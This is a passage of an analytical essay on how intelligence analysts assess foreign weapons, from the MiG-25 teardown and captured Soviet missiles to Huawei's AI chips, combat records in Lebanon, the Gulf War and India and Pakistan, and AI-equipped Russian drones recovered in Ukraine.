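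The wing's main structure turned out to be welded steel, as were the skins over the fuselage fuel tanks. The radar used vacuum tubes, and the team saw no sign that it could pick out targets flying below the aircraft. Many cockpit panels and switches were identical to those in late models of the MiG-21. DIA also compared its earlier speed estimates with the limits that Belenko reported:

| Condition | DIA's earlier estimate | Belenko's account |
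|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Mach 0.82 (540 knots) | Mach 0.98 (640 knots) |
| Above 57,000 feet, with missiles | Mach 2.80 | Mach 2.83 |
| Above 57,000 feet, without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0 |

The estimates for high altitude were almost exactly right. The National Museum of the United States Air Force's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-25* says that the aircraft's capabilities "were not discovered until 1976", which is too strong, at least for speed. DIA wrote that the examination generally confirmed its earlier assessments.

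The error at sea level came from an inference about materials. Dense air at low altitude presses hard on a fast aircraft, so the strength of the structure may limit its speed. This pressure rises with the square of speed, so an increase from 540 to 640 knots means the airframe could bear about 40% more pressure than DIA had assumed. DIA thought the extensive use of steel skin probably explained the difference. Analysts could not tell what the skin was made of from photographs of the reconnaissance version in East Germany, but they had used them to work out the aerodynamics. That part of the assessment held up because the interceptor had no readily recognisable aerodynamic changes.

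The steel added weight, and Japanese experts found the aircraft much heavier than expected, according to an Associated Press report of 30 September that is also in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. HistoryNet gives it a turning limit of 4.5 g, or only 2.2 g with full fuel, which is low for a fighter. Its range was also disappointing. *Bonanza or Bust?*, a 1976 magazine article that the CIA kept on file, put the interceptor's range at 1,200 miles, against 2,100 for the F-4. It also noted that the United States had tracked the reconnaissance version, which had the same shape and name but performed very differently, over much longer distances in the Middle East.

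The inference that failed most publicly was that such a fast aircraft must also be a superior fighter in other respects. Early news coverage presented the MiG-25 as the world's fastest, highest-flying, longest-range and most powerful fighter-interceptor. A month later Joseph Harsch, a columnist for The Christian Science Monitor, called it a "Potemkin village" and virtually useless. This was an overcorrection, because the aircraft still had a use. The Soviet Union had designed it to counter the B-70, an American bomber that never entered service, but US Air Force reports in a third file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describe its new main task as intercepting the SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft that flew very high and fast.

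*Bonanza or Bust?* also called Belenko's aircraft a crude, early version with riveted-on patches. DIA, however, dated its manufacture to between December 1975 and March 1976 and considered it typical of the newest production. The same article reported that the engines were as advanced as anything from General Electric or Rolls-Royce. DIA interpreted this mixture as deliberate, with Soviet designers using proven parts and simple methods wherever these would do and sophisticated ones only where necessary. Rough riveting therefore does not show that a maker was incapable of finer work.

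The examination also had gaps. Japan planned to return the aircraft in mid-October, and some questions went unanswered because they needed detailed laboratory work that the two governments did not plan to do. Belenko had flown without missiles, so the team had none to examine.

### What Israel captured

Israel captured large amounts of Soviet equipment from Arab armies in the Six-Day War of June 1967. The Pentagon most wanted the SA-2, the surface-to-air missile that was shooting down American aircraft over Vietnam. The CIA had already obtained manuals and other information, and The National Interest's *The CIA Got Top-Secret Soviet Weapons. Here's How* (2020) quotes a July 1966 memo that partly credited them with reducing losses. American engineers still wanted the hardware, especially the Fan Song radar that guided the missile, because they hoped to learn how to jam it.

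Israel was slow to share, and one American memo suggested that it hoped to trade access for arms. The two governments eventually agreed on a three-phase effort called Project MEXPO. Joint teams would examine equipment in Israel and then study some of it in the United States, after which Israel would give or sell certain items to the Americans. The National Interest says that the United States gained full access, including to the Fan Song radar, but the National Security Archive's summary of the records says that the radar and computer vans were too badly damaged to exploit. Analysts could therefore study the missile but little of the electronics that made it effective.

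Other collectors had filled part of this gap without touching the equipment. Grey Dynamics reports that in February 1966 an unmanned American aircraft flew near an SA-2 and gathered data on its fuze signals and final guidance before the warhead exploded. Data from this and later flights helped engineers improve jamming equipment. For anyone who wants to defeat a radar, its signals in use are often more valuable evidence than the materials and wiring that a broken one can reveal.

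The weapon of most interest in the October 1973 war was the SA-6, a newer mobile missile. Grey Dynamics quotes a report that Israel captured a complete unit on the west bank of the Suez Canal, and that the SA-6 was the only type of weapon in the war that American forces had no first-hand experience with. The article lists the capture under 1967, but Israeli troops did not cross to the west bank until 1973. Officials expected the unit to go to the United States to test countermeasures, but Grey Dynamics found no verified report that it did.

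According to American records quoted in The National Interest, the captures of 1967 also gave analysts insight into Soviet design criteria, quality control in production and "research and development philosophy". Unlike a missile's range, such findings carry over to weapons that analysts have not seen. An Arab army's SA-2 might have been an older model than those around Moscow, but the same industry made both.

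### Copies and export versions

Equipment also travelled in the other direction. In September 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired the Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of its target, at Chinese MiGs. By the usual account, one missile failed to explode, and China recovered it and passed it to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied it. The National Security Archive identifies the resulting missile, which NATO called the Atoll, as a copy of the Sidewinder's AIM-9B version.

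American specialists later took the copy apart, and the US Air Force drew up a plan for continued work on an Atoll fuze. The Atoll was a Soviet product with an American design. It proved that Soviet factories could manufacture a heat-seeking missile in quantity, but not that Soviet engineers could have designed one at that date without the recovered example. Many North Vietnamese MiGs carried Atolls and had limited success with them, but that record also depended on the pilots and their opponents.

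Export versions create a different problem, because the maker designed the item but has something better. The Soviet Union, for example, sold its allies and Arab states a version of the T-72 tank called the T-72M. It closely resembled the Soviet army's T-72A but kept a turret of solid cast steel, whereas the front of the T-72A's turret had a non-metallic filling between layers of steel, which gave better protection against some kinds of warhead. A later export model, the T-72M1, had the filling, but the Soviet army soon began to receive the T-72B, which had thicker and more elaborate armour.

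A laboratory that cut up a T-72M could measure its turret perfectly and still learn nothing about the filling in the T-72A's turret. Analysts who treated the result as a measurement of Soviet armour would underestimate that armour, and engineers might then design an anti-tank weapon that worked only against the customers' tanks. The National Interest says that Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon gave the Pentagon invaluable information on the T-72. Since Israel was fighting Syria, that information came from an export customer's tanks, and the same caution applies to the T-72's combat record in Arab armies.

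Some customers buy the same model as the maker's own forces, and some buy an older model that those forces still use in large numbers. Analysts who assume that every export is weakened, and add a margin for what the maker kept back, can therefore overestimate the home version. The safest way to avoid this error is to examine a specimen from the maker's own units, which is why Belenko's aircraft was so valuable. Without one, analysts can compare examples from several customers. If the same component varies between buyers, the maker is probably adjusting it for export, and the best example gives a minimum estimate for the home version.

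### Who made Huawei's chips

Analysts now use the same methods to study AI hardware. Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese alternative to the Nvidia chips that most companies use to train and run AI models. Each contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep the dies busy. A teardown laboratory typically strips away the packaging, photographs the die and cuts through it to examine the transistors under an electron microscope. Each manufacturer's process leaves characteristic shapes and dimensions, so the laboratory can often tell who made the die even if the package carries another company's name.

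In October 2024, people familiar with a teardown by TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, said that it had found a Huawei Ascend 910B processor made by TSMC of Taiwan. Huawei responded that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, which also cites earlier reports that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, made the chip. If SMIC had made all of the 910Bs, they would have been strong evidence that China could produce advanced AI processors by itself. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) took the teardown finding as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips reliably.

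A year later TechInsights examined several samples of a newer model, the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights concluded TSMC had made the dies and also found parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, an older generation, and says the findings suggest Huawei was drawing on a stockpile of foreign parts.

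A working Ascend chip therefore combines the capabilities of several makers. Huawei's engineers designed it, and its speed is fair evidence of their skill, but in these samples the printed circuits came from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea. Someone who tested only the finished processor would credit all of it to China. The difference matters because a stockpile of foreign parts runs out, whereas a domestic factory can keep producing them.

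Teardowns can also mislead in the other direction. Both Bloomberg reports concern small numbers of chips, and neither establishes what share of Huawei's output has foreign dies. Even if Chinese factories had made 45% of the total, a laboratory that opened five chips at random would find that TSMC had made all five about one time in twenty. Real samples are not random, because a laboratory buys what it can get. Those chips may come from older batches, and the factory may have changed suppliers by the time the laboratory publishes.

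Investigators also can't tell from a die how its buyer obtained it. Tom's Hardware argued that Huawei could not have ordered so complex a design through an intermediary without TSMC noticing. The teardown could identify who made the silicon, but investigators would need orders, invoices and shipping records to find out who had it made.

### Materials, numbers, doctrine and software

Disassembly works best for finding out what something is made of and where it came from. *Understanding the Enemy* (Smith and Tranchemontagne, 2014) describes how American specialists in Iraq examined explosively formed penetrators, roadside bombs that fire a slug of metal through armour. The copper liners were very pure, and the marks on them pointed to a heavy press of a kind uncommon in Iraq. Together with other intelligence, this showed that the bombs came from abroad. The specialists could also estimate how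 many different presses the makers had used. In another case, investigators used the serial numbers on 16 radio modules from bombs in Iraq to trace them to a shipment of 6,000 that had gone from the United States to Iran through a company in Singapore.

Examining captured equipment reveals much less about quantities. One MiG-25 with a recent date of manufacture showed that the production line was still running, but not how many aircraft it produced each month. Examiners can do better if they recover many specimens with serial numbers, or if they check how many of a rival's weapons work. In the Gulf War of 1991, naval mines helped deter American forces from an amphibious landing in Kuwait. Planners had counted the mines without accounting for how many worked. Later examination found that many were inactive, and some had no batteries or sensors, according to Smith and Tranchemontagne.

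Analysts mostly need human sources to learn doctrine. The US Air Force reports on the MiG-25 appear to draw on Belenko's debriefing, though censors have removed the source's name. According to the reports, ground controllers directed every interception through a data link, while the pilot followed his cockpit indications and worked the throttles. Against an SR-71 he would approach head-on, 7,000 metres below the target, and hold Mach 2.34 to save fuel, protect the engines and suit the radar. Analysts could not have learned that speed by measuring the airframe. The aircraft could fly considerably faster, and an analyst who assumed that Soviet pilots would use all of its speed would have planned for the wrong attack.

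Software is harder still to analyze, even in old equipment. The DIA team understood the structure of the MiG-25's radar antenna well but could not tell what its fifteen inputs were for, or whether a pilot could enter new waypoints into the navigation system during flight. Examiners can answer some such questions if they have power and test equipment, which is one reason they prefer a working system to a wreck. With modern software, they also need to get past encryption and reconstruct programs from the machine code.

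The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) is now preparing for rivals' weapons that contain AI. Its fiscal 2025 report, *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, describes the work of a group that DOT&E runs with DIA. The group provides realistic opponents for testing American weapons, using real foreign equipment when it can get it and physical or digital imitations otherwise. Its database covers about 3,380 threats and more than 2,000 imitations, targets, models and foreign items. The report lists the use of AI in adversary systems among the subjects the group evaluated that year.

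Most of the detail concerns electronic warfare, meaning the jamming and deception of radars and radios. The group researched 38 AI-enabled projects in this field and produced 19 reports on how to model such threats and test against them. DOT&E does not say that any of the 38 involved a captured system, and it publishes no estimate of any rival's AI capability, so the figure measures only American activity.

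The reports also cover rapid reprogramming and online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting itself while in use. Online learning would weaken an assumption behind most of the work described above, that one unit of a given model behaves much like the next. Two jammers could leave the factory identical but respond differently to the same radar a month later because they had received different signals in between.

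## Weapons judged by their performance in a client's hands

Analysts never get to examine most foreign weapons in a workshop, so they judge these weapons by how they performed in combat, often in the hands of a client state whose crews, mechanics and commanders have little in common with the maker's. A combat record is observational evidence, because nobody assigned the weapon to crews of known skill or chose an opponent to make the trial fair.

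### Syria's air defences in Lebanon, 1982

When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, Syria had Soviet surface-to-air missiles in the Bekaa Valley. *The Bekaa Valley War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Israel destroyed 19 missile batteries without loss and calls this the first major defeat of modern air defences. By Israel's count, its pilots also shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft.

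CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), a joint memorandum by several American intelligence agencies, reports that the Syrians blamed their massive defeat on their Soviet weapons and not on how they had operated them. The defeat may also have shocked the Soviet defence establishment. A former director general of Israel's defence ministry recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that a senior Czechoslovak officer who had been studying in Moscow in 1982 told him so. This is a secondhand recollection, ten years after the event.

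The American agencies thought the Syrians were avoiding the real problem. They agreed that Israel had better weapons, but considered its leadership, training, motivation and command more important. A senior Israeli air force officer also thought the Syrians would have lost in exactly the same way even with the best fighter in the world. General Rafael Eitan, the Israeli chief of staff, complained that the war had made it hard to judge the MiG-25 because the Syrians did not know how to fly it. Matthew Hurley's article on the battle, published a few years later in Airpower Journal's *Winter Fireside Readings*, had the subtitle "Lessons Mislearned?"

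None of these witnesses was neutral. Israeli officers had reason to credit their own pilots, and Syria wanted better weapons from Moscow. Syria did receive better weapons, including new radars, new interceptors and SA-5 long-range missiles with Soviet crews, but the CIA memorandum attributes the increase in aid more to Moscow's wish to repair relations than to Syria's need for any particular weapon.

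Blaming the user also doesn't fully excuse the maker. The memorandum says that Syrian training for air combat still followed the rigid Soviet tactics that had proved disastrous in 1982. If the Syrians were flying as the Soviet Union had taught them to, their defeat was also evidence about the Soviet air force. Observers could learn little from it about Soviet engineers, but a good deal about what the Soviet state might be able to field.

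Other fighting suggests that the missiles could be effective. Soviet-made missiles had helped Egypt challenge Israel's command of the air during the War of Attrition of 1969–70. In 1983 the first American air strike on Syrian forces in Lebanon "ended in disaster", in the words of Trench Art, a newsletter. Syria had received more Soviet help by then, so the strike is not directly comparable with the earlier Israeli attack. Still, an analyst who had watched only the Israeli attack would have struggled to predict the outcome of the American one.

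### Iraq's T-72s, 1991

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's largely Soviet-equipped army out of Kuwait. According to Rochlin and Demchak, many commentators concluded that advanced weapons had beaten simpler ones and that the best investment was in even more advanced weapons. Critics replied that after the first few days the fighting had looked more like a structured training exercise.

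In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) sought to explain why the coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 in the attack, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, another one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high.

Much of his evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. One American troop with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 Iraqi T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis fought back, returning fire and counterattacking after they lost their positions.

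Biddle gives two reasons not to judge the T-72 by this record. First, the US Marines fought mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without the M1A1's thermal sights or advanced armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Second, at the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, a resident opposing force with simulated T-72s almost always beat visiting American units that had M1A1s. The resident force trains there constantly and knows the ground, so it uses its equipment unusually well, but its results show that a force with T-72-class equipment need not lose as the Iraqis did.

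The Iraqis made elementary mistakes. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil they remove. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand around theirs, which marked each position from thousands of metres away and barely slowed a tank round. American crews saw rounds go through the sand, through the vehicle behind it, and on into the distance. Iraqi observation posts sent no warning of the attack. Many crews were out of their tanks because they had learned during weeks of bombing to shelter elsewhere, and some thought the first explosions were another air raid.

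Biddle doesn't think poor skill is a sufficient explanation either, because other armies had fought about as badly and still inflicted heavier losses on their attackers. He argues that skill and technology interact, so that advanced weapons make an opponent's mistakes far more damaging but help much less against an opponent who makes none. A thermal sight can find a tank behind a heap of sand in a storm, but it can't detect one that stays below ground until the attacker is close.

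Biddle tested this with a computer reconstruction of 73 Easting that let researchers change one condition and rerun the battle. The simulated Americans had thermal sights and control of the air unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Iraqis behind sand piles, no warning (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| Iraqis properly dug in, no warning | 5 |
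| Iraqis behind sand piles, warned | about 2 |
| Iraqis properly dug in and warned | almost 50 |
| As in the real battle, but no American thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis behind sand piles, warned; no American thermal sights | 39 |
| As in the real battle, but no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| As in the real battle, but American units strung out on the march | more than 25 |

The Americans lost three more vehicles when the Iraqis only dug in, and almost no more when the Iraqis only had warning. When the Iraqis did both, they destroyed almost 50 vehicles, more than 70% of the American force, although adding the two effects together would give a total of only about five. The value of the thermal sights also varied. They saved 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and 37 when the Iraqis had warning. An analyst therefore cannot work out how much a bad user reduced a weapon's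 performance in one battle and add the same amount back when judging how it would do with a better user.

The simulation's assumptions overstated the Iraqis' skill. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the program gave both sides American-level skill in everything except the mistakes he deliberately introduced. The run with almost 50 losses therefore describes a highly trained army with Iraqi equipment. It doesn't show what Saddam Hussein's army would have achieved if it had only dug better positions and had working radio communications.

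The political scientist Daryl Press made the main reply, arguing that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough to produce the outcome. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, which Press took as proof that skill could be enough. He drew the same conclusion about technology from Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi T-72s fought M1A1s at very short range and still lost heavily.

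Biddle answered that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, and defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, whereas the coalition mostly attacked prepared positions. He also denied that the Iraqis at Wadi Al Batin had shown any skill. At least 76 T-72s had scored only four to eleven hits there, firing at point-blank range from stationary positions. He also objected that Press had changed the question from why losses were uniquely low to why the war was one-sided. That objection is fair, but Press's question is closer to the one most analysts of foreign equipment ask.

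Other critics gave more credit to air power or to the coalition's better awareness of the situation, and two of them objected that Biddle relied too heavily on one simulated battle. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, rejected the air power explanation and credited the better training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

If skill alone would have been enough, as Press held, the Iraqis would have lost badly even in better tanks. Biddle suspected that they would have done about as badly with American equipment. If either is right, the Iraqi record can't show whether the T-72 was a good tank, because a good tank would have produced nearly the same record.

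Individual hits are more useful evidence, because once a round strikes, the gunner's skill no longer matters. Press argued that T-72s could not penetrate the M1's armour even at close range. Biddle replied that shots into the thinner sides and rear had penetrated, and that the Iraqis had knocked out four M1A1s at Wadi Al Batin. Both may be right about different parts of the tank. But T-72s hit the front of an M1 at most seven times in the war. The Iraqis were also using export versions of the T-72 and firing the ammunition they could get, whereas a Soviet regiment might have had better rounds.

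### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Pakistan is a much stronger client than Syria or Iraq was. China supplies 80% of Pakistan's arms imports, according to *Weapons 'Made in China'* (Saxena, 2026), a study for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Pakistan has received 20 J-10CEs, the export version of China's J-10C fighter. These can carry the PL-15, a radar-guided missile for hitting aircraft far beyond the pilot's sight. Neither the fighter nor the missile had a known combat record until 7 May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir and the two air forces fought at long range.

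Pakistan first said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, including three French-made Rafales, and later said six. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, acknowledged that India had lost aircraft. He gave no number and rejected the claim of six. Anonymous American officials said that Pakistani J-10s had shot down at least two aircraft, one of them a Rafale. The head of the French air force, General Jérôme Bellanger, said he had seen evidence of three losses: a Rafale, a Russian-made Su-30 and an older French Mirage 2000.

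In August, India's air chief, A. P. Singh, claimed that his forces had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft. He cited electronic tracking data. Pakistan denied losing any.

India and Pakistan both accept that India lost some aircraft. One was very likely a Rafale, since the American and French accounts agree and France risked its reputation by admitting the loss. The claim that Chinese missiles shot the aircraft down rests on statements by Pakistani and American officials. India's claims about Pakistani losses have less outside support, but the lack of photographs doesn't refute them, because wreckage from a long-range hit may fall where only the losing side can reach it.

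On 12 May the Indian air force displayed pieces of a PL-15 that had come down in India, including one from a largely intact missile. The debris proved that Pakistan had fired the weapon, and its markings identified the export version, the PL-15E. It did not show that any PL-15 had hit anything. A missile that reaches its target normally detonates, so well-preserved debris comes mostly from missiles that missed and is a poor guide to the weapon's reliability. The landing site gives a useful minimum for the missile's range only if the analyst knows where the launching aircraft was. A laboratory could learn much more from the seeker, motor and electronics, as examiners of captured equipment did with older missiles.

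The range of the PL-15E seems to have mattered a great deal. Its maker advertises 145 kilometres. Indian officials later said that their pilots had expected a reach of about 150, while Pakistani officials said the shot that downed the Rafale was fired from about 200. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a missile flies farther if it is launched high and fast, and it has less distance to cover if the target is flying towards it. If the accounts are right, India treated an advertised figure as an upper limit and lost an aircraft partly for that reason. By Biddle's argument, a mistake like this does severe damage when the enemy has an advanced weapon.

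Pakistan's use of the missile also depended on equipment that China had not made. Pakistani officers described a Pakistani data link that connected the J-10Cs to Swedish-made radar aircraft. A fighter could then keep its own radar off, which made it harder to detect, and aim with information from an aircraft farther back. China's air force has its own radar aircraft and data links, which may be better or worse. The J-10C worked in May 2025 in combination with Swedish and Pakistani equipment, and nobody has tested how it would have done without that equipment.

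India's orders and tactics affected the result too. An Indian defence attaché said that India had lost aircraft because its political leaders had initially told the air force not to attack Pakistani military sites or air defences. Chauhan said that India had made tactical mistakes and corrected them before flying again two days later. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, which Saxena sees as some indication that Pakistan's Chinese radars and anti-aircraft missiles had failed. Within a week, Pakistan's use of Chinese weapons had therefore produced evidence that they were excellent and that they were poor. India had changed its targets and methods in between, so neither result measures the quality of the weapons alone.

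The battle provides a lower bound on what Chinese equipment can do. If the American officials are right, Chinese fighters and missiles can destroy modern Western aircraft when a well-trained air force uses them as part of a good network. China's own forces probably have a longer-ranged version of the missile. But an observer who doesn't know how many missiles Pakistan fired can't work out their success rate. The result is also weak evidence of how Chinese pilots, who have not fought a war for decades, would perform.

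### The same weapon in several hands

The best remedy is to compare how one weapon performs in several armed forces. If it fails in the same way for users who differ in training, wealth and climate, the most likely cause is the weapon itself.

The Takshashila Institution study provides material for such a comparison. Saxena says two Chinese products, the VT-4 tank and the CH-4B drone, were deficient for several buyers.

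Complaints about the VT-4 come from Thailand and Nigeria, and both concern heat. Thai crews have spoken of barrels melting when they fire more than a safe number of rounds. In December 2025, according to Saxena, a Thai VT-4's gun burst while firing and badly wounded all three crew members. Nigerian crews reportedly had to let the turret cool for 30 minutes between engagements. Because the two armies share a specific complaint, their reports are better evidence than if each had described a different problem.

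Even so, the study's summary refers to repeated "thermal and metallurgical defects", and the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The Thai army has not announced why the barrel burst. Commentators suggested faulty metal, while Thai ordnance officers seem to blame soldiers for overusing or misusing the gun. The Nigerian complaint comes from a single website, under a headline that calls the VT-4 a "Temu Tank". Both countries are hot, and sustained fire heats any tank's gun. The study reports no such trouble in Pakistan, which also has a hot climate and bought VT-4s, but the Pakistani army may have kept any problems quiet.

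Selection makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose one buyer in five would complain publicly about any tank. If an analyst picked two buyers at random, both would complain only 4% of the time. But eight countries bought Chinese tanks between 2015 and 2025, and the chance that at least two of eight such buyers complain is about 50%. An analyst who starts from two complaints therefore needs to ask the other six buyers too. The study also doesn't compare the cooling times of Nigeria's Chinese tanks with those of the T-72s and old British Vickers tanks its army runs. Comparing them would remove most of the effect of Nigeria's climate and some of the effect of its crews.

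The CH-4B has a longer record. Saxena reports that Iraq had 20 and that eight had crashed by 2019. Algeria had several crashes between 2014 and 2021, two of them a month apart during training. Jordan bought six in 2016 and put them up for sale three years later. Because three buyers had trouble, it is less convincing to blame Iraqi mechanics alone.

But these three users are less independent than they seem. All fly over desert, where dust and heat wear out engines, and none makes its own parts. The study counts crashes but doesn't give flying hours, so a reader can't tell whether a CH-4B crashes more often than other drones of its type. Jordan may have sold its drones because the United States wanted it to buy American ones, although earlier reports said it was unhappy with their performance. Algeria seems to have stayed with the CH-4B, and Iraq went on to buy its successor. Repeat orders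 are weak evidence of quality, because price and politics also influence them.

Buyers of Chinese weapons repeatedly run short of spare parts, and Saxena argues that China's state companies often neglect weapons after selling them. If so, the fault lies with the maker's customer service rather than its engineering. China's own armed forces are closer to the factory and can give it orders, so they won't necessarily have the same trouble.

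The problems with the JF-17 fighter, which China and Pakistan produce together, may come from both its users and its design. Myanmar grounded its JF-17s in November 2022 after radar failures and cracks in the airframes. Sanctions had cut off Western parts, and Myanmar had to bring in Pakistani technicians because its own could not make the repairs. Pakistan has kept its roughly 95 JF-17s in service, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the user. But Saxena also reports technical failures and crashes in Pakistan, and cites specialists who describe a fault in how the radar separates aircraft flying close together. Better maintenance would not fix that fault if it lies in the radar's design.

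Saxena herself warns against assuming that all Chinese weapons are poor. Her clearest evidence of an industrial weakness comes from a submarine that no customer has yet sailed. In 2017 Thailand ordered one with a German diesel engine, which Germany could not supply because of the European Union's arms embargo on China. China offered its own CHD620 engine, and Thailand held out for years before accepting it in August 2025. Delivery is now due in late 2028. Thai crews and mechanics could not have caused this delay, which shows that China depended on a foreign engine to meet the original contract, but not that its own engine is bad.

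## Recovered drones that carry AI

Analysts have learned a good deal from drone wreckage in Ukraine about who made the parts, but much less about how well the software works, because a circuit board looks the same whether the program that ran on it was good or bad. Tank armour is easier to assess, since examiners can cut through it and measure it.

### Tracing a drone to its maker

In September 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with drones it called Geran, which closely resembled Iran's Shahed models. Iran denied supplying them. To rebut this, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023) compared debris from Ukraine with debris from the Middle East. The smaller drones, Shahed-131s, had the same size and shape in both places, the same honeycomb material inside the wing stabilisers, and nearly identical engines with wooden propellers. Some parts had also broken in the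 same way on impact.

A match of this kind shows a common design, but doesn't by itself show whose design it is. DIA traced the design to Iran using a strike on Kurdish groups in northern Iraq on 28 September 2022, for which Iran had publicly claimed responsibility. The Shahed-131s recovered there matched those from Ukraine. The case for the larger Shahed-136 was a little weaker because it relied more on photographs, and DIA wrote only that the engines "appear to be" an Iranian model.

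The method works because two unrelated factories are very unlikely to produce drones that match in so many arbitrary details. Those details have little effect on how far or how accurately the drone flies. For example, DIA's list of matching parts includes the processing module's case and cover but not the program inside, and identical cases could hold quite different software.

A finding about origin can also go out of date. *Beyond Tracing*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that investigators in 2023 found one of the first Russian-built copies of the Shahed-136, and that its navigation unit was Russian but contained a foreign chip. In the three years after it obtained the design from Iran in 2022, Russia made dozens of changes to the drone's navigation, communications and warhead, according to Digi24's *Cum construiește Rusia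 mașinăria de război a viitorului*. By then, nobody could tell from the airframe's shape who had written the software.

### Two drones from 2025

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the DIU, publishes details of the parts it finds in Russian weapons. In June 2025 it described the V2U, a strike drone that Russia was using near Sumy. The drone carried a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The Jetson Orin is a small computing module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. Later that month the DIU reported the same module in the MS series, a new version of the Shahed-136 (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*).

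| Part | V2U | MS-series Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Nvidia Jetson Orin (American) | Nvidia Jetson Orin (American) |
| Camera | Sony light sensor (Japanese) | Infrared camera |
| Satellite navigation | A single GPS module | Iranian Nasir system, resistant to jamming |
| Radio | Modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | Modem for video, flight data or group commands |

Most of the V2U's other hardware was Chinese, including its storage, rangefinder and control electronics, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*.

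Interfax-Ukraine quotes the DIU as saying that the single GPS module "probably" meant the Russians had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, and that the drone "presumably" compared its camera images with photographs of the terrain loaded before take-off. This is a reasonable reading, but the designer might also have fitted only one GPS module to save money.

The DIU has described the V2U's targeting inconsistently. It said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously, but the DIU's parts database, as quoted by SMG Conferences, lists only "automatic targeting possible". The drone's modem is one reason to prefer the weaker wording. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the modem used a Ukrainian mobile network, so an operator could in principle have watched the video and chosen the target.

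The Shahed raises the same doubt. Serhii Flesh, a Ukrainian specialist in military electronics, published the first photographs of one with an AI module on 19 June 2025. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, reports that its radio let operators steer it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. The DIU said that the Jetson allowed the drone to compare camera images with stored models and select targets automatically. Tom's Hardware reported that Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian general, called it a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. Klochkov had the same hardware to go on as the DIU, but he described what the drone did rather than what its parts made possible.

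### Drones without antennas

Better evidence came a year later, after a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the attack and explains why Ukrainian specialists concluded that no pilot had chosen the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The memory was unencrypted, so they could see stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

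Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. The module alone is weaker proof, since the drones of 2025 also had it and could have had pilots. A missing antenna rules out control by radio, but not through a fibre-optic cable, which both sides in Ukraine also use. A drone without an antenna may also have no pilot and just fly to fixed coordinates. Even a drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna might use its camera only to navigate, but the code rules this out if the specialists have read it correctly.

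Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists supplied the interpretation of the code. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a recovered Molniya without an antenna, whose computer Ukrainian specialists identified as a different product, the FlyCore FC-202. Russia may have built the drone with more than one computer, or someone may have misidentified the board.

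In August 2026 the DIU reported finding a Jetson Orin module in a new cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. The module "may indicate" the use of AI and shows the need for tougher sanctions, according to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. The agency was therefore advocating a policy as well as examining the missile. Its hedged wording suggests that it had not read the missile's software.

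### From the processor to the hit rate

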